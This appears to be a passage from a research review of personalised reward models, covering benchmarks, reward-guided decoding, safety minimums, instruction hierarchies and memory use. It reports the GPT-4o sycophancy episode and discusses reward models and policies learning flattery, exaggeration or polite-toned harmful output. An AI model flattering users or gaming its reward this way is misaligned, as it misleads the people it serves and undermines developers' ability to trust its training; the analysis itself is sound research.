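A person's choice among a few responses is weak evidence of what they want, since they saw only those few. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) therefore used questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each post has a title, which asks the question, and a longer description of what the person needs to know. A language model turned each description into a rubric of about five points that a good answer should cover. The system being tested sees the title and the person's earlier posts, but not the description or the rubric.

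Two annotators judged whether the rubrics for 100 questions matched the description and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 5. The people who had asked the questions did not take part. Swapping the histories gives better evidence that the data is personal. Answers covered the rubrics up to 39% better when the policy had the person's own earlier posts than when it had none, and up to 62% better than when it had someone else's posts.

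*Personalized RewardBench*, a separate benchmark from PersonalRewardBench, uses these rubrics to build 2,830 preference pairs, one per person. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, with access to the person's history and a limit of 100 words. Its instructions listed the rubric's points as things to cover in the chosen response and to avoid in the rejected one.

Five annotators then divided the responses among themselves and rated each from 1 to 5. The team regenerated the responses the annotators criticised. The table shows the range of average ratings across the benchmark's three subject areas.

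| Quality | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Covers the person's rubric | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

The rubric accounts for most of the difference, as the researchers intended. But the chosen responses are also a little more accurate, relevant and helpful in every subject area, so a reward model can often pick them without knowing anything about the person. In one pair, a bored doctoral student asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen response recommends a frank conversation, while the rejected one suggests a new research focus and never mentions the supervisor. Most readers would prefer the chosen response whoever was asking, because it answers the question.

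Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, and averaged 74.6% across the three areas. Neither it nor the other general models in the main comparison had any information about the user, so these scores measure how often a person's needs coincide with generally good advice, not how well a model adapts to the person. When Gemini also had the history and the rubric, it scored 98% to 99%, which is unsurprising because the same rubric had determined which response was right.

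Some of the pairs also differ in style. Simple classifiers that used only function words such as "the" and "but", or only features such as sentence length and punctuation, picked the right response 61% to 65% of the time. Several reward models did hardly better. But the reward models probably weren't using exactly the same clues, because paraphrasing every response changed their accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

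### Personalised methods on the new benchmark

The personalised methods did no better than good general models. The best general scalar model had an average accuracy of 70.9%. The table shows the average accuracy of the personalised methods with two sizes of Llama, with and without a profile.

| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
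| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The benchmark's main results for these methods come from the 8B model without profiles, so they don't measure personalisation either. Adding profiles helped in 12 of 15 cases with the 8B model but in only 5 of 15 with the 3B model. The choice of base model often mattered more than the profile. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 11 points lower with the larger Llama than with the smaller one.

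The benchmark also lacks the past choices from which VPL and PAL normally learn about a user, and has only one question per person. The researchers had to redesign both methods to read a written profile, and trained them on Chatbot Arena, where people ask different kinds of questions. The low scores show that the methods don't transfer easily to this setting, but they don't show that the methods fail where users have supplied choices.

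### Why raw history lowered accuracy

Giving general reward models a person's ten most relevant earlier posts made them less accurate. *Personalized RewardBench* offers two reasons. The models were trained only on prompts and responses, so a long history was unlike their training data. The history also doesn't specify what the person wants now. For example, someone's posts about ethnomusicology and open-source software don't specify whether an answer about boredom should discuss the supervisor.

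Another reason may be how the pairs were made. Gemini wrote both responses with access to the person's history and instructions to use their interests in each. In the example, even the rejected response mentions the student's ethnomusicology and computing. A reward model that relies on links between the response and the history would find them in both, and might prefer the wrong one.

Predicting a rubric first worked better. The researchers trained a language model, which they call a planner, on other LaMP-QA questions with known rubrics. The planner takes the new question and the person's history and lists the points the person will probably want an answer to cover. The reward model then receives those points instead of the history when it scores the responses. Its accuracy recovered to the level without a profile and often exceeded it.

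A planner works out in advance what matters to the person, the step that models had trouble with in *EVALUESTEER*. However, it may also learn which points people generally want covered in answers to a given type of question. Comparing it with a planner given only the question, or one given another person's history, would show how much of the gain comes from the person's own history.

### A correlation over six reward models

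*Personalized RewardBench* also claims to predict how well reward models work in use. The researchers used each of six scalar reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and then to train that same small model with PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the results from 0 to 100 by how fully they covered each person's rubric. Before PPO training, the small model averaged 13.6.

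| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 21.9 | 32.9 |

The best model on the benchmark was also the best in use, but the worst on the benchmark came second in both tests. The rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, it would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A random ordering would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

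The paper puts more weight on another measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which was 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO. NDCG weights the top places most heavily. With six models and the paper's formula, any ranking that puts the right model first scores about 0.90 or more, even if the other five are in reverse order. These figures therefore show little beyond the fact that the same model came first on both lists.

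The researchers give 95% confidence intervals of about 3 points either way to show that the rankings are reliable. These intervals apply to each model's accuracy, which comes from hundreds of pairs, but not to the correlation, which comes from six models. Four of the six are within 3 points of one another, so their order on the benchmark is uncertain.

The test is partly circular because the judge uses the same rubrics that determined the right response in each pair. The judge agreed with human annotators about which response was better in 97.5% of pairs, but each pair contrasted a response that covered the rubric with one that avoided it. Telling those apart is much easier than grading 16 similar responses from a small policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave rejected responses an average of 0.39, while people gave them 0.12, so it often credits points that a response barely covers.

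The PPO results were also unstable. The policy trained with the 8B Skywork model scored 36 on lifestyle questions but only 4 on the arts and 2 on society. The researchers had turned off the usual penalty for diverging from the starting policy, which makes such collapses more likely. Personalized RewardBench predicted these results better than PersonalRewardBench, whose rank correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, but six models are also too few to establish that difference.

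### Policy accuracy

Training a separate policy for every user would cost too much, and best-of-N sampling makes each user wait for many responses. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, therefore studied reward-guided decoding, in which a personalised reward model steers a shared policy as it writes. At each step, the method takes the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the token v with the highest combined score:

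score(v) = ln π(v) + λ · r(v)

Here π(v) is the policy's probability for the token, r(v) is the reward model's score for the text with that token added, and λ sets the reward model's influence. Suppose a policy explaining warfarin gives "anticoagulant" a probability of 0.6 and "blood-thinner" 0.3, treating each as one token. For a patient who likes plain language, the reward model scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If λ is 2, the totals are −0.51 + 0.4 = −0.11 and −1.20 + 1.8 = 0.60, so the policy writes "blood-thinner".

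Policy accuracy tests the combined score on ordinary preference pairs. Rezk and colleagues sum the score over all tokens in each response and count how often the chosen response gets the higher total. Reward accuracy uses the reward model's score alone. The table shows both for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on Reddit TL;DR.

| Reward model | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
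| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Fixed model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| None (policy alone) | not applicable | 64.6% |

LoRe kept nearly all its accuracy, but the other reward models in the table made the policy worse at ranking than it was alone. Across eight methods, the Kendall correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the policy. It is the share of method pairs that are in the same order on both accuracies, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.08 means that the method with higher reward accuracy also had higher policy accuracy in only about 54% of pairs. On PRISM, the correlation was 0.17 to 0.29.

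With only eight methods, these figures also can't rule out a moderate relation. The PRISM figures are particularly uncertain because policy accuracy is slow to compute, so the researchers used one test pair for each of 139 people. The fixed reward model was 77.9% accurate on those pairs but only 64.5% on all the test pairs. That was still the best result on the full test, where LoRe scored 56.5%. Rezk and colleagues also found that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its published PRISM results, which they attribute to problems in how the dataset was prepared. This helps explain why other teams could not match those results.

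Part of the gap between the two accuracies comes from scoring unfinished text. Most reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for half a sentence may mean little. However, GenARM, a reward model designed to score one token at a time, did no better than the policy alone on TL;DR. The scoring rule may also contribute, because the combined score is a sum over tokens, which tends to penalise long responses, while the score for the policy alone is an average.

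### Comparing output with what people wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that already exist. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The policy generates a title from an abstract, and the test compares it with the researcher's own title. Their main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the real title is "Learning to rank with few labels" and the policy writes "Ranking from few labels", the two matching words make up half of the policy's title and a third of the real one, which gives a score of 40 out of 100.

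Pref-LaMP also contains preference pairs, in which the chosen title is the real one and the rejected title belongs to a paper on a similar subject. The table compares accuracy on these pairs with the quality of the titles. The last two rows use no reward model. Instead, the policy has eight of the researcher's past examples in its input, either picked at random or retrieved because they resemble the new abstract.

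| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1, 0.5B policy | ROUGE-1, 3B policy | ROUGE-1, 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | not applicable | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Fixed reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 35.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Random examples | not applicable | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples | not applicable | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

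The fixed model and LoRe differed by 19 points in reward accuracy but led to equally good titles. The second version of LoRe matched the fixed model's accuracy, yet its titles were worse on average than those of the policy alone, and their quality varied widely between runs. Across all methods, reward accuracy correlated slightly negatively with ROUGE-1.

The preference pairs partly explain this. A reader who knows nothing about the researcher can often tell which of two titles describes the abstract, and the fixed reward model was right 85% of the time. High accuracy on these pairs may therefore reflect how well the title matches the abstract, and the policy can already write titles that match. The fixed model and LoRe may also have scored almost the same because the reward rarely changed which word the policy chose.

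Examples worked best for policies of 3 billion parameters or more. The 7B policy scored about 3 points higher with retrieved examples than with the best reward model, while the 0.5B policy scored slightly lower with them than with no examples. In-context reward models often ignore the labels on a user's examples, but a policy can imitate the wording of the titles directly. Some of the gain may not be specific to the user, because any researcher's titles would show the policy what academic titles look like. Testing with another person's examples would separate the two effects.

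Judging the outputs with the same reward model that guided them would have hidden these failures. GenARM scored its guided output above the unguided output in 99.8% to 100% of cases, although with the 7B policy the guided titles were slightly further from the real titles than the unguided ones were.

Selecting among finished responses has a similar problem, so guided decoding isn't the only cause. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) sampled 64 responses to each prompt in nine datasets and measured how much closer the closest one came to the user's own text than a single sample did. The best of four general reward models captured at most 23% of this possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the datasets. A much smaller network did better on all nine after training on the policy's own responses, labelled by their overlap with the user's text. When this network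 was used to guide decoding instead, the results on two of three kinds of task were about as good as picking the best of two to four samples. Guided decoding can therefore help a little when the scorer was trained on the kind of text it will score.

### What shared words can show

Measuring overlap with a user's own text shows whether a policy has come closer to what that person would write, without a reward model or AI judge that could distort the result. This makes it a reasonable test for titles, emails and other text that a policy writes on someone's behalf. It is less suitable for answers to questions because, as Salemi and Zamani point out, a person asking a question wants a response that meets their needs rather than one that copies their style.

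Scoring against a single reference text also penalises good alternatives, an objection that *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (2025) raises to earlier datasets in the LaMP series. "Ranking from few labels" might please the researcher as much as the original title, or more. Overlap measures also disagree. Ma and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest run of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps, with BLEU, which counts shared phrases. The two gave the same response out of 64 the top score in only 12% to 37% of cases. With that many responses, some will also match the user's words by chance, so part of the possible gain is probably not personal.

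Older evidence suggests that such measures miss what readers value. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, asked experts in seven fields to choose between long answers and explain their choices. None of the automatic measures they tested predicted the experts' preferences. Ma and colleagues leave a study with human readers for future work, so the 3-point difference on Pref-LaMP does not show that any researcher would notice or prefer the higher-scoring titles.

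### Testing with returning users

Ryan and colleagues call for a large dataset of people who repeatedly return to a chatbot and give feedback. PRISM participants spent about 70 minutes on average on the whole task, so their data can't show whether a preference lasts. A record of several hundred choices per person would let researchers measure accuracy for individuals, and fit a reward model to someone's first month of choices and test it on the second.

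A study could also ask returning users to compare responses adapted to them, responses adapted to someone else and unadapted responses, without telling them which is which. If people liked the first two equally, any improvement over the unadapted responses would be general rather than specific to the person. Repeating some comparisons would show how consistent each person is, which limits how accurately any reward model could predict their choices. Ratings given after people had tried to use the answers might differ from their first impressions. Preferences may also change over time. Someone who always picks the short answer in the first week may want more detail by the tenth, and a reward model fitted to the early choices would then train the policy to give answers that are too short.

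## Limits on how far a reward should follow the user

A reward can match what users say they like and still train a policy that serves them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

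A new reward seems to have been part of the cause. OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable responses. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment and did not quantify each change's contribution.

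OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. A reward model fitted to each user's ratings could make sycophancy worse, because it could learn which opinions each person likes to have confirmed.

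OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer more personalisation, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the version of GPT-6 that free users get, partly to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

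### What people choose and what they later endorse

A thumbs-up records a first reaction, and the same person may judge the response differently after acting on it. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that the two judgements differ systematically. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but they reward agreement more reliably than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity or status. Kazeev and Phan would therefore judge advice by its results where possible, such as whether a business plan produces a working business.

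Training a policy on health outcomes can also reward deception. If exaggerating the danger of a high INR made more patients ring the clinic, the policy would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan accept this objection and rule out such lies, no matter how much good they do. The policy may still choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor would.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, addresses the same tension. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the current version, dated 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's warnings that a model that optimises for immediate approval fails people in situations they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what they "really" want risks paternalism. If a user is about to send an angry email,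 the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. Anthropic similarly wants its model Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

A reward model that follows this guidance should prefer a response that raises the concern and leaves the choice to the user over one that softens the email without telling them. Ratings collected immediately may not teach the model this preference, because some people will find the warning annoying. Asking users to rate the response again a week later would help, although people who had stopped using the product wouldn't reply.

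### A weighted sum and a minimum

A developer can limit how far the reward follows a user by adding a safety score that applies the same standard to everyone. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted sum:

total = 0.8 × user reward + 0.2 × safety score

Another way is to reject every response whose safety score is below a minimum, then choose the remaining response with the highest user reward. The two methods can give opposite results.

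| Response | User reward | Safety score | Weighted total | With a safety minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 | Rejected |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 | Chosen |

A safety weight above 0.3 would also put response 2 first. But, as in a weighted rubric, a high enough user reward can still make up for poor safety. With equal weights, a response with a user reward of 1.0 and a safety score of 0.1 gets 0.55 overall, while a response with 0.4 and 0.6 gets only 0.50. With a minimum safety score, as with the veto in *V-Rubrics*, no user reward can make up for failing the safety requirement. Kazeev and Phan recommend this structure for accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they treat as constraints on how a system may pursue a user's goal.

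The difference matters more as reward models become more steerable. Hong and colleagues' model followed safety labels even when they were reversed, so a user whose past choices favour harmful responses could get a user reward that also favours harmful responses.

A minimum safety score treats 0.51 as no worse than 0.99 if both pass, although a developer can also keep safety in the weighted sum. Kazeev and Phan suggest refusing when every response fails. In GRPO training, if every response in a group fails and gets the same low reward, none differs from the group's mean, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

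A minimum also requires a safety score with a fixed reference point, as in *RLBFF*. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model have no such point, so they could all be 0.5 higher, and response 1 would then pass with 0.6.

### Errors in the safety score

An error of 0.1 in the safety score changes the weighted sum above by only 0.02, but under a minimum it can change whether a response passes. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. It shows the results for a response with a true safety of 0.4, which should fail, and one with 0.7, which should pass.

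| Minimum | Unsafe response passes | At least one of 16 unsafe responses passes | Safe response fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 94% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

The third column matters for best-of-N sampling. If all 16 responses are unsafe, the sampler will probably find one that the safety model overrates. A stricter minimum reduces this risk but rejects more safe responses. Reinforcement learning can do more harm. For example, if the safety model rates polite responses as safer than they are, the policy can learn to give harmful responses in a polite tone.

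A minimum safety score also protects only against the harms it measures. Before the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users. The flattering responses would probably have met the minimum on a safety score with the same focus.

### Which preferences a floor may override

The case for letting users decide what counts as a good response starts with doubts about who would decide otherwise. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. Most used fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate the model, and in one influential project 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. Kirk, Bean and colleagues also argue that goals such as "helpful, honest and harmless" attract wide agreement only because they are vague enough for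 people to interpret them differently. A reward that adapts to each user gives more of these decisions to the person who will read the response.

Kazeev and Phan reply that many widely held preferences are harmful. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of survey respondents said that taking a bribe on duty was never justifiable. In the European Union, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Such views can be sensible responses to bad institutions, but an assistant that helps people act on them also helps keep those institutions going.

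Kazeev and Phan therefore propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference may override. Above it, they want a system to adapt freely to local conventions, such as date formats and levels of formality, and to adapt its advice on real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. Career advice that assumes an individualist outlook would be incompetent for someone who puts family first. Sorensen and colleagues also accept some outer limits on pluralism, so the dispute is largely about whether the limits or pluralism should come first.

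One objection is that the floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it belongs to some tradition, but argue that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own probabilities, and lawfulness against whether rules are applied predictably and impartially.

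This defence is strongest for accuracy and weaker for some of the views that Kazeev and Phan most want to exclude. They admit that no external benchmark settles questions about gender roles. But under their test, a disagreement that no benchmark settles counts as a legitimate trade-off if both sides are compatible with the floor. Requiring lawfulness doesn't exclude such views where the law itself discriminates, and they note that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. To exclude them, the floor would need another principle, such as equal treatment.

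Kirk, Bean and colleagues suggest taking that kind of principle from human rights law. They think it is dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements that affect whole societies, and want developers to stay close to existing legal systems. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that regulators, researchers and affected communities can challenge it. The public could also vote on the floor, but the result could depend on the voting rule, as it does when reward models combine people's preferences.

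In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues question whether anyone can specify values in advance, for one user or for everyone. They argue that the situation affects what a value means, how to act on it and how much it matters. For example, avoiding unfairness may mean approving fewer loans that would push people into debt when the setting is lending, but missing fewer diagnoses when it is medicine.

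Arzberger and colleagues imagine an annotator under acute stress comparing two responses to a request for advice on stress. The annotator picks the sympathetic response over the practical one because they need comfort that day. Training then treats this as a preference for sympathy in every situation, since nobody recorded the annotator's state. Arzberger and colleagues propose recording annotators' reasons and circumstances, and asking real users about theirs while they use the system. They offer an argument and a research agenda but no experiments. Context-aware reward models already address part of the problem when someone can describe the situation in words, but people often struggle to describe their own values.

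A fixed minimum safety score is compatible with this view if the score depends on the situation. Instructions on which warfarin doses to withhold might score 0.8 when a doctor is asking and 0.3 when a patient is. With a minimum of 0.5, the response passes for the doctor and fails for the patient. But anyone can type "I am a doctor", so a developer must also decide whose statements can change the safety score.

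### Whose instructions come first

AI companies have published rules for conflicts between instructions. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its Model Spec gives every rule and instruction a level of authority, and that the higher level takes priority. Neither developers, who build products on the model, nor users can override the hard rules at the top, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Users can generally get the model to insult them for fun, though, because the rule against abuse is only a default. Developers set the terms of their products within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within those terms. Mowshowitz finds this ranking essentially unchanged in the October 2026 version.

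Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, also distinguishes three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and users. Their instructions generally carry weight in that order, though not strictly, and operators cannot remove certain protections for users. The January 2026 text sets a few hard constraints. Otherwise, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and rely on Claude's judgement, as an employer might with an experienced professional.

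The two approaches could differ when a doctor asks for technical detail from a public helpline whose system prompt specifies plain language. Under OpenAI's ranking, the helpline's instruction takes priority if it really conflicts with the doctor's request. Claude might reason that the operator had patients in mind and would not object to a technical answer for a doctor. OpenAI's ranking is easier for the operator to predict, but Claude's approach may handle unforeseen cases better.

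Both documents describe how a policy should behave, but the rewards used in training must reinforce the same priorities. OpenAI considers agreement with the Model Spec, among other things, when it sets rewards. To apply the ranking, a reward model needs information about who wrote each instruction. Researchers could test this by moving an instruction from the system prompt to the user's message and checking whether the reward model's output changes when it should.

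Hard cases are the most useful for such a test. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples in the Model Spec, so they give little guidance when principles conflict. The rules are also a goal that OpenAI has not fully reached. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

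### When personal information improves a response

The October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on context, including memories of earlier conversations. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without generalising too far, overriding the details of the current request, or revealing private information.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, tested whether people like responses that use their memories. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to extract personal details, preferences on about ten topics and 100 recent requests. They could edit the result, and they added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers retrieved nine relevant memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one response with them and one without. Each participant then compared pairs of responses to their own requests.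 After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained.

The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the use of memories.

| Instruction | Preferred response with memory | Preferred response without memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
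| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The more the instructions encouraged personalisation, the less people liked it. The result also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude's responses with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but Gemini's without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. These figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use, because the researchers picked the 15 pairs per person where memory made the biggest difference.

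Automated judges chose personalised responses much more often than participants did. In 291 pairs where a participant had called one response much better, participants chose the response with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 81.1% for a Skywork reward model with the memories in its input. A policy trained on those Skywork scores could therefore learn to bring up personal facts more often than people want. Without the memories in its input, Skywork tended to favour the response without memory, and its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.8%.

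The researchers then built a reward model for this decision. A language model read some of the participants' choices and proposed criteria to explain them, then merged these into about a dozen. Some concerned memory, such as whether the evidence justified a response's assumptions about the person, and others concerned length, format and general quality. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each criterion. The model was 72.8% accurate on people not in its training data, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 59.6% for a judge given the criteria without learned weights.

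Much of that accuracy had little to do with memory. The reward model gave its two largest weights to having more headings and being longer, and it was still 67.0% accurate without the memory criteria. Part of the rest may come from differences between the three models that wrote the responses. The study's figures imply that always picking each model's more popular version, with or without memory, would be right about 64% of the time. The researchers have not yet used their reward model to train a policy.

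### The privacy cost of a profile

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* warns that a predicted preference is not consent to collect, keep or disclose personal information. Someone may like a response that takes their divorce into account but still object to the company storing that fact. The reward model also learned its standard from many people, so it may misjudge what a particular user considers intrusive. The researchers asked participants to leave out sensitive information, so the study provides little evidence about health, religion or money, where unwanted use would probably upset people most.

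A profile detailed enough to steer a reward model can reveal a lot about a person. The profiles in *EVALUESTEER* include views on God and on people of other religions, which anyone with access can read. A short list of numerical weights reveals less at a glance, but the developer still has to record which choices came from the same person. The situational data that Arzberger and colleagues want would be even more intrusive, because it could include people's moods, religion and personal circumstances.

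These drawbacks are hard to justify when the benefit is as small as Cai and colleagues found for new PRISM users. Some facts matter a great deal for a particular request, but they don't always have to come from a stored profile. A doctor who asks about warfarin can mention their profession in the question.
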